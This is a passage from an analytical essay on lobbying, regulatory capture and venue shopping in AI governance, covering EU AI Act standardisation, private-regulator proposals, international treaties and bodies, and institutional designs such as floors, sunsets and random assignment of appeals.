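| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Microsoft and IBM had four each, as did China's Huawei.

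The count relies mostly on LinkedIn, and the Commission put the committee's real membership at more than 200. The count may overstate the share of consultants, because they have a good reason to advertise a seat on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to expect bias in what people report about themselves.

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. But in its February 2026 reply, the Commission said a questionnaire had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the public can't see how many people answered or whether "independents" includes consultants.

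CEN and CENELEC's reply, which the Commission attached, doesn't give a count. They say that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and that they have made efforts "beyond what was customary" to inform people, including a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Even the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

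In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 25, 2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness.

The number of members may matter less than how much time each can spend. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. Large companies can pay someone to do this for years. The EU funds some of their opponents, including the consumer group ANEC, which gets about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation, which gets €366,000. A small-business group also leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, so large companies don't control every important position.

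### The reform of 2022

Civil society groups take part in drafting but can't vote on the final standards. National bodies vote at CEN and CENELEC, while ETSI lets companies join directly and gives larger ones more votes.

In December 2022 the EU adopted Regulation 2022/2480 to limit this direct corporate influence. Since July 2023, when the Commission requests a standard, only delegates of the national bodies may decide whether to accept the request, which projects to start, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the result. The regulation mainly changed ETSI, because CEN and CENELEC already worked through national bodies.

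Companies can still influence how those national bodies vote. Each body forms its position in a "mirror committee", and Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French committee and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office, while a small German firm can join only the German one. One expert noticed that people from seven countries were voicing very similar opinions, and realised that "they all have the same line manager".

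Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. This gives the company a better chance to influence what each national committee agrees on, but it doesn't give Microsoft three votes, because the head of a delegation must present the position the committee agreed on.

The reform therefore works best against a company that would otherwise have a large vote of its own, and much less well against one that can take part in many countries.

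### Going through the international bodies

Companies can also try to get the text they want from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its electrical counterpart, the IEC. CEN and CENELEC have agreements to give international standards priority when these meet European needs. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones.

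The best-documented AI case concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act's quality management requirements. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also edited the European project on the same subject.

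The international standard didn't fit the AI Act because it covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and people's rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed those rights against its own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and keep only what matched the law.

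The evidence that large companies organised the push comes from an anonymous source, but the Commission has publicly confirmed the mismatch. A company that sells in many countries also has a legitimate reason to want one management system for all of them. The push failed, but the dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

Governments use international standards bodies too. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Many developing countries adopt the agency's standards as policy, so an agreed standard can open markets for the companies that drafted it.

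### Late standards and the Commission's fallback

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 their boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Relying on this group should save time, but it favours people whose employers can pay them to be active.

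One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Each must also pass the Commission's review. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

The delay in the standards helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk rules, which benefited companies that want to avoid them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of slowing the work on purpose. A simpler explanation is that the committee had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which European standards had not done before. The Commission also found problems with the drafts' scope and level of detail when it reviewed all of them in February 2025.

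The AI Act lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies and write "common specifications" itself if those bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications brings the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

This could work like the threat of state laws in the United States, giving companies a reason to accept a reasonably strict standard before the Commission writes its own. But companies have to believe the threat. In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

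The consumer organisation BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that the EU stop using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. This is reasonable, because engineers are well placed to decide how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, but not how much discrimination a society should tolerate. However, many technical choices also involve value judgements. Choosing which groups to compare when testing for bias, for example, affects whose disadvantage the test can detect.

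### Competing private regulators

Some proposals would go further and let AI developers choose their regulator. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators. The government would set the results it wants, and each developer would have to choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those results. Hadfield and Clark developed the idea further in 2023.

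Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that submit to a licensed private body would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a California bill introduced the same year, similarly offered certified developers a legal defence.

Lerner and Tirole's model gives a reason to worry about such schemes. In the numerical example, the sponsor of the weak proposal avoided the friendliest certifier only because users would have ignored its endorsement. Suppose instead that the law gives the same benefit whichever certifier the sponsor picks, and that users adopt anything with a certificate. The sponsor can then pick a certifier with a weight of 1.8, which will endorse the proposal however low its hidden quality. The sponsor concedes nothing and earns 10, while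 users lose 8 on average. People harmed by someone else's AI model don't get to decide whether to trust the certificate.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness. Companies that sold bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and financial rules gave the ratings legal weight. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, which made an agency's credibility with investors matter more.

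Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check whether each private regulator achieves the required results, and would revoke its licence if it didn't. The regulators would then compete on how cheaply they could reach a fixed level of safety, rather than on how little they demanded. In the model's terms, the licence limits how friendly a certifier can be. Ball also relies on audits and the threat of losing a licence. Developers would presumably lose their legal protection if their regulator lost its licence, so they would have some reason to avoid a careless regulator.

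This answer is convincing where failures are frequent and easy to count. Clark and Hadfield give the example of attacks that trick the AI in commercial drones, where a government could compare how often drones under different regulators fail. The answer is much less convincing for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because a lax regulator could have a perfect record until the first disaster. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, so it would need much of the technical expertise that these schemes expect private regulators to supply.

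## Moving rules into treaties, trade agreements and international bodies

Governments belong to many international bodies whose subjects overlap, so a government that expects to lose in one body can often take the issue to another, which is called regime shifting. A large company can join standards committees in a dozen countries, but only governments can conclude treaties, so companies and advocacy groups have often persuaded a government to shift the issue for them.

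### Intellectual property: into trade law and out again

Until the 1990s, the main international body for patents and copyright was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Its treaties let countries refuse patents on medicines, as many poorer countries did, and carried no effective penalty for violations. American drug, film and software companies wanted stricter rules, but developing countries had enough votes at WIPO to block them.

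The United States and its allies therefore took the issue to the world trade talks that began in 1986. There they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter laws, and a country that lost a trade dispute could face sanctions. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires patents to last at least 20 years and to cover medicines.

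Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that rich countries had earlier tried to push intellectual property towards WIPO, to keep it out of the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which was more sympathetic to poorer countries. They later came to prefer trade law to WIPO.

Developing countries and their nonprofit allies then used the same strategy in reverse, raising their objections to TRIPS in bodies that dealt with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, because those bodies' mandates were closer to their interests. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, analyses how this strategy affects international and domestic politics. The countries' efforts produced some new treaties, but more often they produced declarations and new readings of existing agreements.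 These were not binding, but the countries could cite them when they returned to the WTO.

They got part of what they wanted. In 2001 WTO members declared that TRIPS should not prevent countries from protecting public health, and in 2003 they agreed to allow exports of cheap copies of patented medicines to countries that cannot make their own. The change of venue contributed to this, as did the AIDS epidemic and public anger at drug companies. Countries have hardly used the 2003 arrangement, and TRIPS still requires patents on medicines in most member countries.

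### Why a complainant may want a narrower ruling

Trade disputes offer a choice of venue too, because many countries share both WTO membership and a regional trade agreement. One might expect a complainant to file wherever it is most likely to win. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that it also considers who could use the ruling later. A regional ruling mostly affects a few neighbours. A WTO ruling can help the complainant against other members, but it can also help them against the complainant. (WTO rulings don't formally bind later panels, but panels usually follow them.)

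Suppose a country has an 80% chance of winning at the WTO and a 60% chance in a regional body, and that winning in either is worth 10. A WTO victory would also let it challenge similar trade barriers elsewhere, which is worth another 4. If the country has no such barriers of its own, the expected value is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 at the WTO and 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the regional body, so it files at the WTO. If it does have such barriers, and a WTO victory would expose them to challenge at a loss of 11, that victory is worth only 3 and its expected value falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The country then prefers the regional body, even though it is less likely to win there. If there were no regional body and the loss from exposure were 15, it would not file.

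Busch examines two disputes. In one, the United States challenged Canada's protection of its magazines at the WTO, where a ruling could also help it challenge cultural protection in other countries. In the other, Mexico took its complaint about American tariffs on brooms to a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement, which had only three members.

### Whether having many bodies helps the powerful

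Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that powerful states deliberately keep international law fragmented, and that this helps them in three ways:

- Narrow, single-subject bodies make it harder for weaker countries to form coalitions across issues, for example by trading support on patents for support on farm subsidies.
- Overlapping and unclear boundaries make it expensive for international courts and other bodies to turn the rules into a coherent whole.
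- A system that appears to have no designer lets powerful states avoid responsibility for its faults.

Weaker countries also use fragmentation, as they did when they took drug patents to health bodies. Cihon and colleagues accept this, but note that the United States has led most of the successful moves. The history of TRIPS supports both points. Rich countries won the main rule, and developing countries won exceptions to it by changing venue. The United States could then write stricter patent rules into trade agreements with one country at a time, in talks where poorer countries had little to bargain with.

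The first of the three arguments implies that trade talks should suit coalitions of weaker countries, because the talks cover many subjects at once. But trade talks produced TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that stronger countries wanted. Combining issues probably helps whichever side has more to offer in exchange.

### Copyright, platforms and the fight over internet governance

Governments can also take a domestic dispute abroad and apply the result at home. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed stricter copyright rules for the internet, including a ban on devices that defeat copy protection. Film and music companies supported the proposals, but libraries, internet providers and electronics makers opposed them, and the bill stalled in Congress. Bruce Lehman, the official behind the plan, took much of it to a WIPO conference in Geneva in December 1996.

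The conference gave the administration less than it asked for. The new copyright treaty required only "adequate legal protection" against people who defeat copy protection, and left each country to decide what that meant. But supporters could now tell Congress that the United States had to carry out a treaty. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which goes further than the treaty required. It bans both defeating copy protection and the tools for doing it. In return, opponents got a provision that protects internet providers from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, such as removing material after a complaint.

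Technology companies later used trade agreements to protect rules they already had. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada contains two clauses that the companies favoured:

- Governments may not treat an online platform as the author of what its users post when deciding who is liable for harm. This closely follows Section 230 in American law.
- Governments may not demand a foreign company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of letting it sell software. A regulator or court can still require access for a specific investigation.

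The companies expected the first clause to spread American law to Canada and Mexico and to make it harder for Congress to change that law at home. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected to the second effect and tried to have the clause removed, but failed. Congress can still pass a law that breaches a trade agreement and accept the consequences. If it repealed Section 230, as Senator Blackburn's draft AI bill proposed, Canada or Mexico would have grounds to complain but might not want to.

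The source code clause matters more for AI. A regulator investigating a hiring tool could probably still see its code, but a law requiring every developer to submit code before release could breach the agreement. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting similar clauses in WTO talks, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. American support for putting internet rules in trade agreements therefore depended partly on whether the government wanted to regulate those companies.

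States also disagree about which international body should deal with the internet. In December 2012 members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted to give governments a larger role in running the internet, including its system of names and addresses. Each government has a vote at the ITU, whereas a Californian nonprofit called ICANN ran the naming system under a contract with the US government. European telecoms operators wanted the treaty to help them charge companies such as Google for sending traffic over their networks.

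The United States wanted to keep the internet out of the ITU, and Google campaigned publicly for the same thing. Russia and its allies withdrew their most ambitious proposal during the conference, and the operators didn't get the charges they wanted. The final text still went too far for the United States, Britain and most of Europe, partly because an attached resolution gave the ITU a role in internet policy. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. ICANN kept its role, and the US government gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016. A majority at the ITU could write a treaty but couldn't make the countries that hosted most of the internet's infrastructure and companies follow it.

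### One AI body or many

AI has no equivalent of the WTO. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes partly overlapping bodies with no central institution. It cites a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities.

Cihon and colleagues draw on the history of trade and environmental agreements to ask whether a central body would be better than separate ones. A single strong institution can influence subjects outside its remit. Environmental negotiators, for instance, avoid trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. A central body also spares poorer countries and nonprofits from sending people to meetings all over the world. Separate bodies can work against each other. For years, the treaty protecting the ozone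 layer encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

Central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body can also fail to adapt, and a bad one may block attempts to build a better one.

The effect on lobbying is ambiguous, as it was in the models of national and local government. A single body is easier to capture because companies have only one place to lobby, but having several bodies favours whoever can afford to attend them all. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI companies took part in an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, but seemed to give UN meetings less priority.

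They also don't think forum shopping is always harmful. Campaigners for a ban on landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and got a treaty in 1997, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. The landmine treaty has saved lives, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A government that wants to avoid action can also change venue, satisfying voters by sending an issue to a body that is unlikely to do anything about it.

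Moving a proposal to another international body can change it, as happened in an early AI case. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI and wanted the G7 group of rich democracies to back it. The United States blocked it there in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. The resulting Global Partnership on AI began work in 2020 with the United States as a member, but it organised research and projects and had no power to make rules.

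Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body's design matters more than whether one exists, and recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies coordinate. The recommendation is sensible but hard to act on, because by the time it is clear that the bodies are failing to coordinate, governments and companies may already have chosen the ones that suit them.

### The private-sector exemption in the Council of Europe's convention

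The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, and governments fought hardest over whether it should cover private companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the change through the published drafts, and other accounts add who wanted it:

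1. The first draft, in June 2022, applied to public and private actors alike.
2. The draft of July 2023 no longer regulated companies directly.
3. In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They wanted each country to be able to opt in. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country opted out.
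4. The final text, from March 2024, mostly follows the American position. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country must "address" the risks but may choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking other measures, and must declare which it has chosen.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews with people involved in the talks. American officials said they could accept only rules on public uses of AI, because Congress had not given the president power to regulate companies' AI more broadly. This constraint was real, but it also gave American companies the result they wanted. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and other companies took part in the meetings but said little. They realised early that the treaty would not bind them directly, and they sent far fewer representatives after July 2023.

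The two sides reversed their positions on national security:

| | Private companies | National security uses of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Leave out unless a country opts in | Include |
| European Commission | Include unless a country opts out | Leave out |
| Civil society groups | Include | Include |
| Final treaty | Each country chooses how to address the risks | Left out |

American officials hoped that including national security in the treaty would let countries such as China join only if they accepted limits on surveillance. EU governments had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. Each side wanted the treaty to cover what its own law already allowed or required, and neither had a general view about how far an international treaty should reach.

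The Commission also deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiations did not begin until the following spring. It could make concessions on companies because the AI Act would regulate them in Europe anyway, but this left people in countries without such a law less protected. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged members to apply the treaty to them in full. Norway has declared that it will do so.

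Civil society groups had less influence because governments drafted the text in private meetings that excluded them. The groups still helped secure a requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights.

The EU made its concession to get more countries to join, above all the United States. The European Commission (2025) lists ten countries that signed alongside the EU on September 5, 2024, including the United States and Britain. Less than five months later, President Trump took office and rescinded the Biden order on AI that had guided the American negotiators. No country had ratified the treaty when Stoyanova wrote in 2025. A concession made to attract one country can remain in a treaty after that country loses interest. Cihon and colleagues had described a similar bargain in the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without the Senate's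 consent. The United States later left.

### Trade pressure on European digital rules

The second Trump administration has preferred to challenge European rules through tariffs. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. Tariffs give companies with little other interest in the dispute, such as a European steelmaker that can't sell to America, a reason to ask Brussels for concessions on technology law. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules.

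The alternative would have been a formal trade complaint. In *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, Davis (2009) argued that lobby groups and governments on both sides try to choose the trade rules that favour them, and that WTO limits on coercion push the hardest disputes into the WTO. Those limits have since weakened because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, leaving it unable to hear cases since December 2019. Busch's argument suggests another reason to avoid a complaint, since a tariff threat sets no precedent that other countries could use against American rules.

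The pressure worked quickly on Canada. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. The EU has conceded less. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, it promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not name any law, and the Commission insisted that its digital rules were not part of the deal. The Commission fined X in December, and later that month the United States imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine. Both the American complaints and the EU fines continued in 2026.

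The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also gave American companies some of what they wanted, but it had European causes too. The EU kept the duties that most directly affect the largest American AI companies, which are those for developers of general-purpose models.

### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

Developing countries have the most reason to prefer the UN. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies open to all countries: a 40-expert scientific panel that publishes yearly assessments, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others meet. China supports a central role for the UN, where it can expect backing from many developing countries. It has also proposed a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

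The United States told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. As in Dubai, the countries that favored the UN as a venue had a majority. They avoided a similar split over binding rules by giving the new bodies no power to make them. The panel may describe policy options but not prescribe them, and neither body covers military AI.

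Britain has chosen a smaller group. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
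- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and an agreement among them would cover nearly all the most advanced developers. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, September 2026) reports Burnham's claim that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with all three and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Britain also has its own interest in the outcome, since the institute is preparing the international standards that the G20 would discuss. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Burnham's plan needs American and Chinese support, which Britain does not yet have.

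Burnham also wants an international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, although Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. The order is defensible, because a British law would have limited power over models that American and Chinese companies train abroad. Seeking an agreement first also lets the government appear to act while postponing a law that those companies might dislike. Britain does not need an agreement to require incident reports from companies that sell AI there. If the G20 fails to agree in 2027, whether Burnham then introduces a British law will show how far the international talks were an excuse for delay.

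## Institutional designs that resist venue shopping

Lawmakers can't stop firms, advocates or governments from preferring the venue that suits them, but they can make it less worthwhile to act on that preference. They have four ways to do it:

- They can remove the choice, for example by assigning cases at random or giving one supervisor the whole subject.
- They can make the outcomes alike, so that no venue is much better than another. Shared model laws do this, and so to some extent do floors, which limit how lenient any state can be.
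- They can reduce what the winner gets by limiting how much state law a national rule displaces, or for how long.
- They can fix the choice of venue before anyone knows who will gain from it.

### Floors and narrow ceilings

A floor stops a firm from using Congress to get rid of strict state laws, and from looking for a state with no rules. The firm can still lobby to defeat the floor or keep it low. In the worked example, the firm always ranked a floor last, so a bill with only a floor gets none of the business support that helped the car and chemicals laws through Congress. Advocates can still go from state to state seeking stricter rules. Floors are common in federal law, but there is little direct evidence on how much they reduce venue shopping.

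A federal ceiling on a narrow subject limits what a firm can win from Congress. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines to rely on competition instead, and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". States kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. By contrast, the AI moratorium proposed in 2025 would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI.

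But courts can widen a narrow ceiling. The airline law blocks state laws "relating to" its three subjects, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this barred states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. A firm that wins a narrow ceiling in Congress therefore has a reason to go to court for a broader one. The SECURE Data Act's "relates to" clause would give companies the same opportunity.

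### Waivers and deadlines

If states can get waivers, a firm that wins a national ceiling can't be sure it has escaped the strictest state's rules. The contest then moves to whoever grants the waiver, as it has for California's car standards since 2008, even though the law allows few grounds for refusing one.

A deadline addresses a different tactic, getting a subject moved to a federal agency in the hope that the agency does nothing. Under the 2016 chemicals law, states can act again if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes too long to evaluate a chemical. This gives a company that wants protection from state action a reason to help the agency finish on time.

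Some evidence suggests that agencies respond to automatic consequences. A 1984 law would have banned landfilling many hazardous wastes if the EPA had not set treatment standards for them by May 1990, and the agency finished the last large group that month. That threat was stronger than a return of power to the states, because a ban would have affected industry immediately, whereas states may have no bill ready when a deadline passes.

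An agency can also meet a deadline by issuing a weak rule or by finding that there is nothing to regulate. Under the chemicals law, such a finding blocks state rules too. A deadline in an AI law would therefore work better if Congress also said what the federal rule must contain.

### What a sunset changes over ten years

Suppose the earlier worked example runs for ten years instead of one or two, with a 60% chance of strict state rules each year. Without a national rule, the firm expects to pay 45 a year and the advocacy group expects a yearly benefit of 36. Under the weak ceiling, both figures are 20.

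| | Firm's total burden | Group's total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No national rule | 450 | 360 |
| Permanent ceiling | 200 | 200 |
| Ceiling for three years, then no national rule | 375 | 312 |
| Ceiling for three years, then a floor | 431 | 368 |

If the whole national law expires after three years, the firm pays 20 a year for three years and 45 a year for the next seven, or 375 in total. The group gets 312. Compared with having no national rule, the group loses 48, while it would lose 160 under a permanent ceiling. The firm saves 75, compared with 250 under a permanent ceiling. If a campaign in Congress costs 100, the firm will pay for it to get a permanent ceiling but not a temporary one.

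Congress could instead let only the ban on stricter state rules expire and keep the federal rule as a floor. Both sides would then do better than with no national law. Their combined gain is 27, which is what the firm expects to save by not handling differences between states for three years. With these numbers, the ceiling has to last exactly three years, because the firm would prefer no law to a two-year ceiling and the group would prefer no law to a four-year one. A real negotiation couldn't be this precise, but what happens after a ceiling expires matters as well as how long it lasts.

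States may also need time to legislate. If the whole federal law expires and the states take a year to replace it, nobody regulates the firm in the fourth year, and the group's loss grows from 48 to 84.

### How temporary preemption becomes permanent

These figures assume that the ceiling ends after three years. If there is a 50% chance that Congress makes it permanent instead, the group's expected loss rises from 48 to 104.

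In 1998 Congress barred state and local governments from taxing internet access for three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). In 2001 it extended the ban to November 2003 without other changes. Congress then let the ban lapse before renewing it in 2004. By that time, some states had begun to tax broadband over telephone lines, arguing that it was a telecommunications service. Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) counts eight extensions. According to The Tax Adviser's *Legislation bans internet taxes*, Congress made the ban permanent in a trade enforcement law that President Obama signed in February 2016. By then, the original three-year ban had lasted more than 17 years, apart from the lapse.

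Congress reached the same result for credit reporting without repeated extensions. In 1996 it temporarily barred states from adding their own rules on several aspects of credit reporting. The bar was due to expire at the end of 2003, but that December Congress made it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003). FindLaw's *New Law Extends Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption, Imposes New Requirements* reports that California and other states had passed or were passing stricter limits on sharing customers' information between affiliated companies, and that the 2003 law permanently blocked many of these limits.

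In return, the credit industry had to accept provisions in the 2003 law that put new duties on banks, retailers and credit bureaus and gave consumers a free credit report every year. So the sunset gave consumer groups some bargaining power, but only once, because the industry no longer needs a renewal.

Temporary preemption is easy to renew because companies build their business around it and can get an extension added to a bill Congress wants to pass for other reasons. Some renewals may be deserved, since taxing internet access was never popular. Two cases are too few to show how often such provisions expire on schedule. Still, an advocate offered a three-year ceiling on state AI laws should assume it will last at least three years.

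### One lead regulator or one supervisor

If one regulator leads each case and the others can collectively overrule it, they can correct a lenient decision, as they did with WhatsApp's fine, but the lead regulator still controls the pace. A single supervisor, such as the EU's AI Office, removes the choice of regulator but also makes it clear whom to lobby.

American courts have longer experience with this trade-off. Congress requires some challenges to federal agencies' rules to go to one court, usually the federal appeals court in Washington. Mead (2024), in *Choice of Forum for Judicial Review of Agency Rules*, sets out the case for and against this. The judges become experts, the law stays consistent and nobody can shop for a court. But the industries most affected will take a close interest in who becomes a judge there, and the Supreme Court won't see conflicting rulings from other courts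 that might alert it to a mistake.

Critics of specialised courts often cite the Commerce Court, which heard railroad cases from 1910 to 1913. The Supreme Court frequently reversed it, and many people believed the railroads had captured it. Some scholars think judges who hear many kinds of case are harder to capture. If that is also true of regulators, an AI supervisor inside an agency with wider duties might be more independent of AI companies than a regulator that handles only AI, although it would probably know less about AI.

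### Model laws and agreements between states

States can weaken the case for a national ceiling by passing similar laws. But companies can still influence the model that states copy, as Amazon did in Virginia, and each state can still amend its version later. Hung's proposed framework for sharing authority over AI includes federal incentives for state model laws, which could give states a reason to keep their laws aligned.

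A state that doesn't want to act alone can pass a law that takes effect only if others join. LeClercq (2025) reports in *Resisting Federal Preemption* that dozens of states have adopted such conditional bills to replace the twice-yearly clock change, naming the states that must join. Legislators do pay attention to their neighbours. Vermont, for example, withdrew and reconsidered its bills after looking at different approaches in nearby states. But by late 2025 the conditional bills still had no legal effect.

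States could use the same device in AI laws without waiting for Congress, because little federal law prevents this. A state might pass a law that requires outside testing of frontier models but takes effect only once other states with a third of the country's population have done the same. Naming the states would be a mistake, because a developer could then block the arrangement by defeating the bill in one of them.

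An interstate compact, a formal agreement between states, is harder to leave or amend than a model law. Some compacts need Congress's consent, and those without it may be weaker. In 2020 Colorado's supreme court held that a commission created by an insurance compact that Congress had not consented to could not override a state statute. States that wrote an AI compact because Congress had not acted might therefore still need its consent to make the compact binding.

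### Balance and disclosure in standards bodies

Standards bodies can limit how many seats any one interest holds and disclose who employs each member. These rules have to cover the final vote as well as the drafting committee, as an American dispute shows. In 1980 an expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit for wiring in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where members sent it back by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the organisers of this campaign could be liable under antitrust law.

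The EU's 2022 reform protects the final vote, but multinationals can still influence several national delegations. If delegates disclosed their employers, this influence would be easier to notice. Disclosure would take little effort and wouldn't exclude anyone with useful knowledge. Strict limits on industry seats would exclude some of that knowledge, because many of the engineers who understand AI systems work for the companies that build them.

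How well either measure works is unclear, since nobody seems to have compared the standards a body wrote before and after adopting the measure. Balanced seats also don't give small organisations the staff to fill them.

### The lottery for appeals

Courts provide the clearest test of removing the choice of venue. Several parties often challenge the same US federal agency decision in different appeals courts. Until 1988, the court where somebody filed first usually got all the cases, so lawyers raced to file in the one they preferred. In 1980, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, called the race "unedifying" and recommended drawing lots instead.

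Congress adopted random selection of circuits in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Multidistrict and Multicircuit Litigation* (2021) explains that if parties challenge an agency's order in two or more circuits within ten days of its issuance, a panel of judges picks one of those circuits at random. The first entry in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Multi Circuit Petition Report* (2026), from August 1988, lists nine petitions in seven circuits over an energy order.

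The lottery ended the advantage of filing first, but litigants can still affect which circuits are in the draw. Suppose opponents of a rule file in four circuits that they expect to be friendly. If nobody else files, the case will go to one of those four. If the rule's supporters file in four other circuits, the opponents' chance of getting a circuit they chose falls to 50%. Extra petitions in the same circuit don't change the odds, because each circuit gets one entry.

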